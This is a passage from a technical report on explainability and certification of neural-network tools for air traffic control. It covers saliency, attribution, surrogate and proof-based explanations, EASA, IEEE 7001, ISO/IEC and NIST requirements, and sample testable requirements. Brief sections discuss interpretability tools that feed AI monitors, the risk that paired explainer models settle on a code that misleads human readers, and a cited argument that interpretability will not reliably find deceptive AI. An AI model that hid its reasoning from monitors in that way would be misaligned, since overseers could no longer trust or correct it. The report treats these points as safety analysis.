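| Version of the model, the surrounding software and its settings | Which program was running, and who else uses it |
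| Anything the tool carried over from earlier updates | Whether a repeat run starts from the same point |
| Every warning, proposal and confidence value, with its time | What the tool calculated, and when |
| Results of input, output and confidence monitoring | Whether the tool detected a problem |
| Images of the screen, or the data to redraw it exactly | What the controller could see |
| The controller's selections and requests for detail | How the controller used the tool |
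| Radio and telephone recordings | What the controller and pilots said |
| Radar tracks after the instruction | What the aircraft did |

Information carried over from earlier updates is easy to leave out of the record. In the collision avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues studied, the previous piece of advice is one of the inputs, so the same traffic can produce different advice depending on what came before. The clocks of the tool and the radio recorder also have to agree. The tool can change its proposal every 30 seconds, so if the radio recorder is half a minute off, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the controller spoke before the proposal changed.

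If the investigator has every record except what the screen displayed, the log might show that the tool calculated the warning and the right turn at 0:00, but at least three explanations would fit. The message may have appeared at once and the controller may have hesitated. Another window may have covered the message for five and a half minutes. Or a display fault may have changed "right" to "left", and the controller may have lost time working out what was wrong. The remedies would be training, a new screen layout and a software repair, respectively. The controller might remember what happened, but the investigator would have nothing to check that memory against.

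A missing version number causes a different problem. Suppose the provider installed an update overnight and nobody recorded when each desk switched to it. The investigator can run the recorded traffic through both versions to see which reproduces the logged proposals. If neither does, the cause may be a third version, a hardware fault or an input missing from the log, and the investigator can't tell which.

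Even if both versions reproduce the log, the investigator may still not know the cause. Perhaps the tool withheld its proposal until 5:30 and had an outdated flight plan for the northbound aircraft. To find out whether the flight plan caused the delay, the investigator would correct it and rerun both versions. The old version might then propose the turn immediately, while the new one still waits until 5:30. Without knowing which version was running, the investigator can't say whether the provider should fix its flight plan data or the developer should fix the network.

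EASA does not include the model version or what the screen showed in its list for investigators, although it notes that images of the operator's actions may be necessary. Its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities includes configuration control in AI assurance, so a developer should at least know which versions exist. But only a log made at the time can show which version was running at a particular desk.

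## Can an explanation count as evidence of safety?

Even a complete log records only the network's inputs and outputs. An investigator after an accident, or a certifier assessing the network beforehand, needs an explanation method to find out why it proposed a right turn. The explanation is evidence about the network only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed. Even a faithful explanation may not be evidence of safety, because the turn it explains may be dangerous.

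Researchers disagree about how faithful current explanation methods are, and about whether a system that has passed enough tests needs an explanation at all.

### Saliency maps, feature attribution and surrogates

The simplest saliency maps highlight the pixels with the largest gradient, meaning those where a slight change would most alter the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient, (w₁, w₂), describes the model completely because it contains all the weights. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, so it describes only how the output would respond to small changes in the current image. If the network is already certain about a right turn, a small change in any pixel makes almost no difference, and the map can be faint even at the pixels that determined the decision.

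A saliency map also doesn't show how the network uses the parts it highlights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two nearly identical maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, a popular method, starts from a baseline, changes the inputs to their real values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. For example, a model might multiply an aircraft's speed by time to get the distance it will fly. At 8 miles a minute for 6 minutes, the answer is 48 miles. If the baseline is zero for both inputs, speed and time get 24 miles each. If the baseline is 6 miles a minute and zero time, speed gets 6 miles and time gets 42. Both attributions are calculated correctly and add up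 to 48, but someone who saw only the second would think that time mattered seven times as much as speed.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network, like the TAPAS decision trees, and it can produce the same outputs using different factors. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both factors are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well by using race, and its explanation would wrongly be that the model flagged someone for being black. Similarly, if most descending aircraft in a sector are on their way to Madrid, a surrogate of the conflict tool might use the destination where the network used the rate of descent.

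### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps however much of the network the team had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any learning. Another method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised many layers. Someone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative contributions was now unrelated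 to the original.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the random labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

A method that fails this test may still be useful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. Passing doesn't settle much either, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. The test is best treated as a minimum, and developers still use it that way. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier built to be interpretable, whose maps changed considerably, as they should. A certifier could ask for the same check on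 the conflict tool. If the explanation software produces similar explanations for a scrambled copy of the network, its explanations for the real one should not count as evidence of safety.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to newer methods, including some that examine a network's internal workings. (The title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) In one demonstration, a simple classifier did better than chance at telling whether film reviews were positive, using the internal values of an untrained language network with random weights.

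The paper recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a scrambled network, but argues that this won't solve the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour. The conflict tool may have turned the northbound aircraft right because it would reach the crossing point first, or because it was northbound. A developer can distinguish these explanations only by testing the network on different traffic.

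### Measuring faithfulness

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One is to check that the shares add up to the output, as they do in both attributions of the 48 miles. Another is to remove the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output drops.

Removing an input means replacing it with something, such as zero, an average or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which attribution method performs best. A developer could therefore pick the replacement that favours the method already in use. Some replacements also produce nonsensical inputs. For example, setting a cruising aircraft's altitude to zero puts it on the ground at 480 knots, and the network's response to that input is weak evidence of how it handles real traffic.

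A more direct test is to change something inside the model and see whether the attribution predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 internal features of language models. SHAP's importance scores were only weakly correlated with the size of the effects, at 0.26 to 0.28. They did not significantly predict the direction of the effects, and in one version of the test the correlation was close to zero.

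Air traffic data might give better results. But if they didn't, an explanation could correctly identify closing speed as important and still be wrong about whether a higher closing speed made the network more or less likely to propose a turn. A developer who relied on that explanation to correct the network could make it worse.

### Fifty explanations of choices the network did not make

An advantage of a surrogate is that developers can measure how often it agrees with the network. Rudin doubts that this helps much, because even if 90 per cent of the explanations are right, the user can't tell which ones are wrong.

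Suppose a decision tree agrees with the conflict network in 95 per cent of 1,000 conflicts. In the other 50, the tree explains a choice that the network did not make. Suppose too that 20 of the 1,000 conflicts involve a descending aircraft.

| Conflicts | Number | Tree and network disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 980 | 35 | 96.4% |
| One aircraft descending | 20 | 15 | 25% |
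| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Nearly a third of the false explanations concern 2 per cent of the traffic, where the network itself may also be least reliable. False explanations are likely to cluster in rare cases like these because the tree is trained for overall agreement with the network. Getting all 20 of the rare conflicts wrong would lower that agreement by only two percentage points.

The user may not be able to tell which explanations are false, but software can detect these 50 by comparing the tree's answer with the network's, and can withhold the explanation when they differ. The controller would then get no explanation for most conflicts with a descending aircraft, which is better than a false one. The remaining 950 are harder to check, because the tree and the network may agree for different reasons, as in the example about race. To test a reason, developers have to change the input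 named in the tree's explanation and see whether the network's proposal changes.

A high rate of agreement also means little if the network nearly always makes the same choice. The TAPAS planning tool reconsiders each waiting flight every 10 simulated minutes, so a flight due to leave at noon goes through about 72 decisions. If the flight ends up with roughly the average delay of 10.7 minutes, at most 11 of those decisions added to it, since each addition is at least a minute. A surrogate that always output "no extra delay" would agree with the network about 85 per cent of the time without explaining any of the network's decisions.

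Kravaris and colleagues describe the explanations from their decision trees as "high-fidelity". A certifier would need to know how often the trees agree with the network when it adds delay, particularly for the flights it delays most. But Kravaris and colleagues wanted operators to feel comfortable handing over control and to have time to explore the solutions. For that purpose, a planner working on tomorrow's traffic can tolerate some false explanations.

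EASA has stricter objectives for another kind of surrogate, a learned model that replaces a slow physics simulation. The developer has to establish how accurate the original simulation is (SU-01), and identify, document and reduce the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces (SU-02). EASA's explainability objectives include nothing as specific for a surrogate that explains a network, but they probably should, since a certifier may rely on that surrogate's output just as heavily.

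### Explanations with a proof

Some methods guarantee that their explanations are faithful. They look for a set of inputs that, when held fixed, keeps the network's answer the same. A program called a solver proves that this holds for every value the other inputs can take within a stated range. Researchers call the result an abductive explanation.

For the conflict tool, a solver might prove that the positions and speeds of the two aircraft are enough to make the tool propose a right turn, whatever a third aircraft is doing. This explanation would be perfectly faithful but alarming, because the tool would propose the same turn even with the third aircraft in the way. The proof guarantees only what the network does, not whether it is safe, and here it would give the certifier a very good reason to refuse approval.

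Scale is the main limit. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or block it, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out huge groups of patterns at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially with network size. They work best on small networks, or on a small range of inputs around a single case. The explanation may also be too long to use. If it takes 180 of 200 inputs to determine the turn, the guarantee holds but a controller can't learn much from it.

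If a solver can analyze the network, a certifier may not need an explanation. It would be more useful to prove that, for all traffic within a certain range, the network never proposes a turn that leaves aircraft less than 5 miles apart.

### Anthropic's tools are not a primary line of defence

Much current research on explaining networks concerns large language models. Anthropic long aimed to understand the mechanisms of its Claude models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

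The way developers train such tools is one reason for caution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a model's internal activity and another to reconstruct the activity from that description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions become more informative during training, but nothing explicitly rewards them for being faithful, so the two models could in principle settle on wording that serves as a code between them and misleads a human reader. The team checked its main findings by independent methods, including other interpretability techniques, and a certifier should expect the same checks.

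Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts, and that they can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, the line between interpretable and opaque models is less sharp than most of this debate assumes, but a certifier would still need to know what the neurons do together in unusual traffic.

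### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters most to patients is whether a treatment or a diagnosis is reliable.
2. Careful trials can show this even if nobody knows how the treatment works. Doctors used aspirin for some 70 years before researchers discovered its mechanism, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood.
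3. Medical theories have often been plausible and wrong, and treatments based on them have harmed people. A convincing explanation is therefore weaker evidence than a good trial.
4. If a rule demands explanations, it may exclude the more accurate system, and patients will pay for the difference.

London concludes that regulators should first ask for proof of accuracy in a clearly defined use. TAPAS planners took a similar view of CASA, an opaque program they already trusted.

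Scott Robbins reaches a related conclusion in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He argues that people want explanations of decisions that have consequences for them, not of the process that produced those decisions, so many uses of machine learning need no explanation. Where a decision does need one, someone has to check that the machine relied on acceptable considerations. But according to Robbins, anyone who knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

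London's third premise fits the evidence on faithfulness well, since explanations of networks can also be plausible and wrong. Robbins's last step is weaker. A controller knows that the aircraft's positions, speeds and maximum altitudes are acceptable grounds for a turn and that the airline's nationality is not. The controller can therefore reject a bad reason, but can't work out from this alone how to combine the good ones into the best instruction for six aircraft at once.

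### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that developers should instead build models that people can read for high-stakes decisions. Such a model is its own explanation, so there is no question of whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

Her argument depends on the claim that readable models are usually just as accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities and not raw pixels. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, with data that included cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the models brought larger improvements, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. She also compares COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest, with a model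 of three rules based on age and past crimes. They are about equally accurate, but COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these inputs, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain an error.

A readable model also makes omissions obvious. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A controller who doesn't know that the conflict tool leaves out weather is in the same position as those judges.

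*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Taken literally, the rule is close to a ban, because nobody can try every possible model. A more workable version would require developers to build the best interpretable model they can and report how it compares with the black box.

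Her argument applies well to the conflict tool, whose inputs are positions, speeds and flight plans. Mallard, the rule-based program from Project Bluebird, shows that a readable program can attempt the same job. Suppose such a program proposed a dangerous turn in 3 of every 10,000 conflicts and the network in only 1. The certifier would have to weigh the two extra dangerous proposals against the ability to find and repair the faults behind all three. If engineers could trace two of the three to faulty rules and correct those rules without introducing new faults, both programs would propose dangerous turns at the same rate, and the readable one would be easier to keep improving.

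The argument is less convincing for images, although Rudin expects some interpretability to be possible there too. Readability also has limits, since an engineer can read every branch of a 5,000-branch decision tree and still be unable to predict what it will do in busy traffic.

### Rare conditions

The usual reply to London is that tests can't cover rare conditions. Aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb as before, testers would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system meets this limit. For failures with "major" consequences, the usual limit is one in 100,000 hours. Confirming that takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 copies running day and night could complete in a little over four months. The draft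 industry standard's ceiling is at about the same point.

Simulators can run faster than real time, but they can only test conditions that somebody thought to include. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because patients may react differently to the same drug, while a network installed in 20 control centres will make the same mistake in all of them given the same traffic.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that explanations would do better. Developers check a surrogate or an attribution method on the traffic data they have, so its faithfulness in rare conditions is as uncertain as the network's performance there. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues similarly that people who see the deep flaws of testing language models from outside often assume that examining their internals has no flaws as serious. Only a readable model or a proof gives information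 about conditions that nobody has tested, and a proof does so only within its stated range.

Other explanations can still guide testing. Suppose an attribution suggests that the conflict network relies on compass direction. The developer can check this by rotating the traffic picture. If the network's proposal changes, that is evidence of the reliance, even if the attribution was only right by luck. If it doesn't change, the developer has lost only a little time. An unfaithful explanation does little harm when it only suggests where to look for faults, but it is much more dangerous when a developer presents it as a reason to stop looking.

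### EASA's fallback

EASA uses "safety risk mitigation" when developers can't open the black box far enough. After planning all the other work, the developer decides whether that work covers the explainability and learning assurance objectives well enough or the system needs an extra layer of protection (SRM-01). The decision also depends on in-service experience, the AI level and criticality. If the system needs that protection, the developer has to provide it (SRM-02).

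EASA suggests monitoring outputs, with a traditional backup, and letting operators turn the function off where appropriate so that bad outputs don't distract them. A longer-term idea is to "license" an AI agent, presumably much as authorities license people.

The fallback can make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the ethics objectives. A developer who can't explain the network must therefore still show what happens when it fails.

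A monitor stops bad outputs from reaching the aircraft, but it doesn't change what the network produces. EASA's stated aim, to minimise the probability that the learned component produces unintended or unexplainable outputs, is therefore a little misleading. How well a monitor works depends mostly on its independence. If the network proposes a dangerous turn once in 10,000 conflicts and the monitor catches 99 per cent of these, one dangerous turn in a million conflicts will get through. But if 5 per cent of the dangerous turns come from false radar data that the monitor also uses, it will miss all of those, and a dangerous turn will get through about once in 168,000 conflicts. A better monitor would hardly help, but a second source of position data could. EASA accordingly notes that the protection may have to meet requirements for independence from the learned component.

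With this approach, the certifier has to understand the monitor rather than why the network proposed the right turn. The monitor is much easier to understand because it can be an ordinary program with traceable code.

The approach works for the conflict tool because checking a turn is easier than choosing one. A network that locates a runway in a camera image is harder to monitor, since no simple formula gives the right answer, but the aircraft may be able to compare the result with satellite navigation. A network that looks for early cancer in a scan may have no independent check until a biopsy is done or the disease progresses, so this kind of monitor can't replace an explanation there.

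## How is a principle written as a requirement that can be tested?

A monitor that blocks any turn leaving less than 5 miles between aircraft is easy to specify because a tester can feed it a bad turn and check whether it blocks it. The requirement "The conflict tool shall be explainable" doesn't define a test. One inspector might pass the tool because the screen shows that the aircraft will come within 2.8 miles of each other. Another might fail it because the screen doesn't show why the network chose to turn the northbound aircraft. Both interpretations fit the wording. As *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) concludes, explainability is relative, so a system can be explainable to one group in one respect and opaque otherwise.

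Engineers who know their product well have the same difficulty. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at the truck maker Daimler Truck to write explainability requirements for one of its driver-assistance features. The participants disagreed from the start about what an explanation was, and their brainstorming drifted towards performance and safety. They then struggled to make the requirements measurable. When they checked the results, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone decide. The study is small and its findings are preliminary, but the initial vagueness clearly lasted to the end.

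### Six parts of a testable requirement

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, based their definition on 229 publications and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They call a system explainable if someone or something gives a particular person information that enables that person to understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. The definition becomes a requirement only when an engineer specifies the person, the aspect and the context.

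*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines this definition with three others. The combined version includes the goal of the explanation, and the paper adds that an explanation can come before, during or after the event. It also separates the system that explains from the system being explained. This separation suits the conflict tool, where an ordinary program can calculate and display the effect of a turn that the network has proposed.

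A tester also needs a measure and a threshold, which makes six parts:

| Part | For the conflict tool | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A qualified controller who has trained on the tool | The developer tests the display on other developers |
| Thing explained | The effect of the proposed turn | Any true statement about the tool counts |
| Situation | Every proposal, with up to 15 aircraft in the sector | The developer tests only in quiet traffic |
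| Content | Both aircraft, their closest distance with and without the turn, and the time left | The screen shows whatever is easiest to compute |
| Timing | Within one second of the proposal | The message arrives after the turn has stopped working |
| Measure and threshold | Controllers accept at most 10 per cent of dangerous proposals | Inspectors argue about what is good enough |

The measure can concern the message's delivery or its effect. Software can check delivery overnight, for example by measuring how often the message appears within a second, but a message that controllers couldn't understand would still pass. Measuring the effect means finding out what controllers do with the message, which takes people and time.

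Leue and colleagues want explanations to help people "measurably", although none of their nine requirements contains a number. They also want each explanation to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. The statement that a turn will leave 10.5 miles could meet that condition because it follows from geometry, but almost no explanation of why a neural network selected the turn could meet it.

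Good wording helps make a requirement testable, but only to a limited extent. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) derives a ten-point guideline for writing explainability requirements. Each requirement should, for example, allow only one interpretation, cover only one thing, and name the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. Six practitioners needed 23.5 per cent less time when a language model drafted requirements and checked them against the guideline than when they wrote by hand. They always wrote by hand first, so practice may explain some of the saving. Ratings by eighteen developers showed no significant difference in quality between the two sets of requirements.

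The guideline omits correctness, although developers had ranked it among the most important properties, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement reflects what people need. "For every proposal, the display shall list within one second the five inputs with the greatest influence on the network" could pass all ten points and still waste a controller's time. Asking controllers what they need isn't reliable either. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which people tend to say yes when offered an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks. The TAPAS planners, who liked the detailed explanations and then mostly ignored them, fit this pattern.

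*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the methods for checking a requirement into controls, which examine documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. It lists seven methods for verifying human oversight and classes all seven as controls, including confirming that an operator can take over at any time. For the conflict tool, a control could establish that the takeover button exists, but only a test could show whether a controller who presses it still has time to order a turn that resolves the conflict.

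### IEEE 7001 and the investigator's ladder

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes a standard that grades transparency by level. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. Winfield, Watson and colleagues wrote the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (7001-2021).

The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 generally requires something a well-designed system of the time would already have, and higher levels go beyond normal practice. An assessor only has to decide whether the feature a level requires is demonstrably present.

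Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of the investigators' scale for robots. The right-hand column applies it to the conflict tool.

| Level | What investigators get | Equivalent for the conflict tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings that they can play back | Radar recordings |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions | Tracks and flight plans received, the controller's selections, instructions sent |
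| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | Each proposal as well, in a format that other companies' software can read |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Why the network proposed this turn |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | Software that replays the event |

This scale is cumulative, so a system reaches level 4 only if it also meets the levels below. The order suits a robot with readable rules better than it suits a neural network. The developer of the conflict tool could easily supply the replay software for level 5, but the tool would stay at level 3 if nobody could log the network's reasons.

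A developer might try to reach level 4 by logging the reasons that a surrogate model gives. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of "honest" information, which should exclude false reasons, but an assessor who checks only whether reasons are present cannot tell whether they are true. The shortened scale also omits what the operator saw on the screen.

On the scale for users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if…?" Level 5 has no definition. The levels aren't cumulative. Controllers would probably get more out of a level 4 function in training than at work, where they have little time for hypothetical questions.

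Companies can apply the standard in two ways. Before designing a system, they can write a "system transparency specification", which sets out the level of transparency each group needs and why. For an existing system, an assessor writes a "system transparency assessment", which gives the level reached for each group and the evidence for it. An assessment of ethical risks should guide the choice of levels, so systems that could do more harm generally need more transparency.

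Winfield and colleagues illustrate a specification with a fictional maker of robot vacuum cleaners for hospitals. The company requires level 3 for investigators and explains that it needs no higher level because the robot has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a conflict tool that has learned complicated behaviour from data would need level 4, which it can't truly reach. An assessment would at least expose that gap, which Winfield and colleagues consider a good reason to assess learned systems.

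The minimum for compliance is very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a conflict tool with a user manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, so a buyer should ask for the levels of all five groups. Trainers and developers have no scale. The drafters also found it hard to set levels when they couldn't foresee why a group would want transparency, which is a good argument for starting from each actor's decisions.

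### ISO/IEC TS 6254 and two kinds of reason

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification that offers guidance for choosing explanation methods but no scale (ISO/IEC, 2025). A developer starts with what a particular actor wants to achieve, such as finding the cause of a wrong decision. The developer then describes the explanation this requires, including the audience's expertise and how broad, complete and deep it should be, and looks for a suitable method.

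The specification sorts methods into four groups. Developers can analyse a system's behaviour through experiments, explain a finished model, build the model from parts that people can read, or design the task so that the model produces informative intermediate results.

It also covers explainability throughout a system's life, from first idea to retirement. For development, verification and deployment, it separates work on the explanation software from how explanations help with the rest of the work. Checking that an attribution method gives different results for a scrambled copy of the conflict network is work on the software. Using the method to find out whether the network relies on compass direction helps verify the tool.

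The distinction between a rationale and a justification is the most useful idea for writing requirements. A rationale identifies something that actually affected the system's decision, while a justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. For example, "A left turn would leave only 4.8 miles" is a justification for turning right, and "The network gave most weight to closing speed" is a rationale if it is true.

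ISO/IEC count both justifications and rationales as explanations, so a requirement has to specify which one it means. EASA's objective that explanations should be valid (EXP-17) does not specify which. A tester checks the facts about the traffic to test a justification, but has to examine the network to test a rationale.

ISO/IEC also allow explanations for end users to be easy to understand at the expense of being faithful to the system's inner workings. This is harmless for a justification, which doesn't describe those workings, but a bad idea for a rationale. An easily understood but false account of how the network works could lead a controller to trust the network in traffic situations where it is unreliable.

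### NIST's accurate explanations of wrong decisions

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They propose these principles for systems that have to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies reasons or evidence for what it does.
- Meaningful: the people who receive these can understand them.
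- Explanation accuracy: they correctly describe how the system arrived at its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system works only within the conditions of its design, and only when it is confident enough.

A system can satisfy the first principle with reasons that are false or that nobody understands, so the first principle needs the other three. Explanation accuracy is separate from whether the decision is right. If the screen correctly shows that a dangerous proposal depends on an out-of-date flight plan, the explanation is accurate although the decision is wrong. A safe turn with an invented reason does no immediate harm, but it may encourage the controller to believe the next invented reason.

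Accuracy doesn't require every detail. NIST's principle allows a short explanation that gives only the critical points, much as a professor explains a topic in less detail to students than to colleagues.

Knowledge limits are the easiest of the four to test. A tester can give the conflict tool traffic that its designers excluded, such as an aircraft type missing from the training data, and count how often it declines to make a proposal. The tester also has to count refusals in ordinary traffic, because a tool that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score.

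Phillips and colleagues wrote that researchers were still developing ways to measure whether explanations are accurate and meaningful. Researchers have since proposed many measures but haven't agreed on which to use. Speith found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications, some of them synonymous or overlapping. A requirement that calls only for "accurate explanations" therefore lets developers choose whichever measure makes their product look best, so the requirement should name the measure.

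### How EASA scales its demands

A test that makes sense for a conflict tool would be excessive for a program that schedules cleaning vehicles. EASA's 2024 concept paper contains about 130 objectives and adjusts each of them to the automation level and the assurance level. An objective can apply from automation level 1A, 1B or 2A upwards, or only at 2B. The assurance level reflects how much harm a failure could do. It determines whether the developer must satisfy the objective and have someone independent check it, must satisfy it without that check, or may choose whether to satisfy it. EASA expects automation level 3 to require more objectives.

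The grades have different names in different parts of aviation. For aircraft components they run from A, the strictest, to D. For air traffic software on the ground they run from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4 or, in another scheme, from AL 1 to AL 5. EASA announced that it would initially accept learned components only if they contained nothing at levels A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3.

An aircraft component at level C was therefore acceptable. EASA excluded SWAL 2 and AL 3, although its table puts them in the same column as level C, so the limit seems to be stricter in a control centre than in a cockpit. If the safety assessment put the conflict tool at SWAL 2, EASA would reject it even if its developer met all 19 explainability objectives. EASA said it would revisit the limit once it had more experience.

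Engineers can sometimes give a component a lower grade because an independent one protects against its errors. EASA does not allow such reductions inside a learned component, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by putting a monitor next to the network and claiming that the network needs less scrutiny.

EASA mostly lets the applicant set the numbers. For example, objective SA-03 requires the applicant to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design assumptions still hold in service. This flexibility is sensible because the systems differ so much, but the authority then has to ask where each number comes from.

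### Five requirements for the conflict tool

These requirements assume that the tool works at EASA level 2A, where it sends an instruction to the cockpit once the controller accepts it, and that its safety assessment gives it SWAL 3. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Actor | Requirement | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whenever the tool proposes an instruction, the radar display shall show within 1 second the two aircraft, their closest distance with and without the instruction, and the time left to send it, so that controllers can refuse dangerous proposals | In a simulator, 61 controllers each meet one dangerous proposal among many safe ones | At most 2 accept it |
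| Trainer | Before a new version enters service, the developer shall give trainers recorded cases of every known kind of failure, so that trainees learn where the tool is weak | After the course, each trainee sorts 20 unfamiliar traffic situations, half of which the tool handles badly | 90 per cent of trainees get at least 16 right |
| Developer | For any proposal under review, the explanation software shall name within 10 minutes the input that most affected the network's choice | In 300 conflicts of each kind, testers change that input to another plausible value and rerun the network, then do the same with an input picked at random | The proposal changes in at least 90 per cent of the first runs and at most 30 per cent of the second |
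| Certifier | With the application, the developer shall report how often proposals leave less than 5 miles in each kind of traffic, using conflicts kept out of development | An independent assessor counts the conflicts and reruns them | At least 3,000 conflicts of each kind, with identical results |
| Investigator | For 90 days after each proposal, the records shall show what the tool received, calculated and displayed, and when | Testers stage 12 late instructions, and an investigator who has only the records looks for the causes | The right cause in all 12, with times correct to 1 second |

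The operator's threshold comes from the earlier example, in which a tool proposes one dangerous turn in 10,000 conflicts and controllers catch nine out of ten of these turns. If at most 2 of 61 controllers accept the dangerous proposal, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true acceptance rate is below 10 per cent. Each controller sees only one such proposal, so a single careless person can't distort the result.

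A display with which only 5 per cent of controllers accept the dangerous proposal would still fail this test about six times in ten. MAHALO recruited 34 controllers in two countries, little more than half the number needed here. If only one dangerous turn in a million conflicts were allowed to reach an aircraft, controllers would have to refuse 99 per cent of dangerous proposals, and confirming that would take 299 controllers without a single mistake. Proving that people will catch the machine's errors is therefore hardly practical for very critical tasks.

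The dangerous proposals should include some whose danger the displayed distance doesn't show, such as a turn into a storm. A separate requirement should set a minimum for accepting safe proposals, because controllers who refused every proposal would meet this one. Even then, the test measures decisions rather than understanding, since a controller who refuses a bad turn out of general suspicion counts the same as one who sees what is wrong with it.

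The trainer's requirement uses a simple version of what ISO/IEC call "simulatability", people's ability to work out a system's output in their heads. Trainees have to predict only whether the tool is likely to do well, not the exact turn. Someone guessing would get 16 or more right about once in 170 attempts. But the recorded cases cover only failures that somebody has found, and no test can measure how many are missing.

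The developer's test also changes random inputs for comparison. If changing almost any input altered the proposal, the network would be unstable, and naming one that does so would mean little. The test can still reject a true explanation. Suppose two other aircraft each block a left turn, and the software correctly names the position of one of them. When the tester moves that aircraft, the other still blocks the turn, so the network still proposes a right turn and the explanation fails the test.

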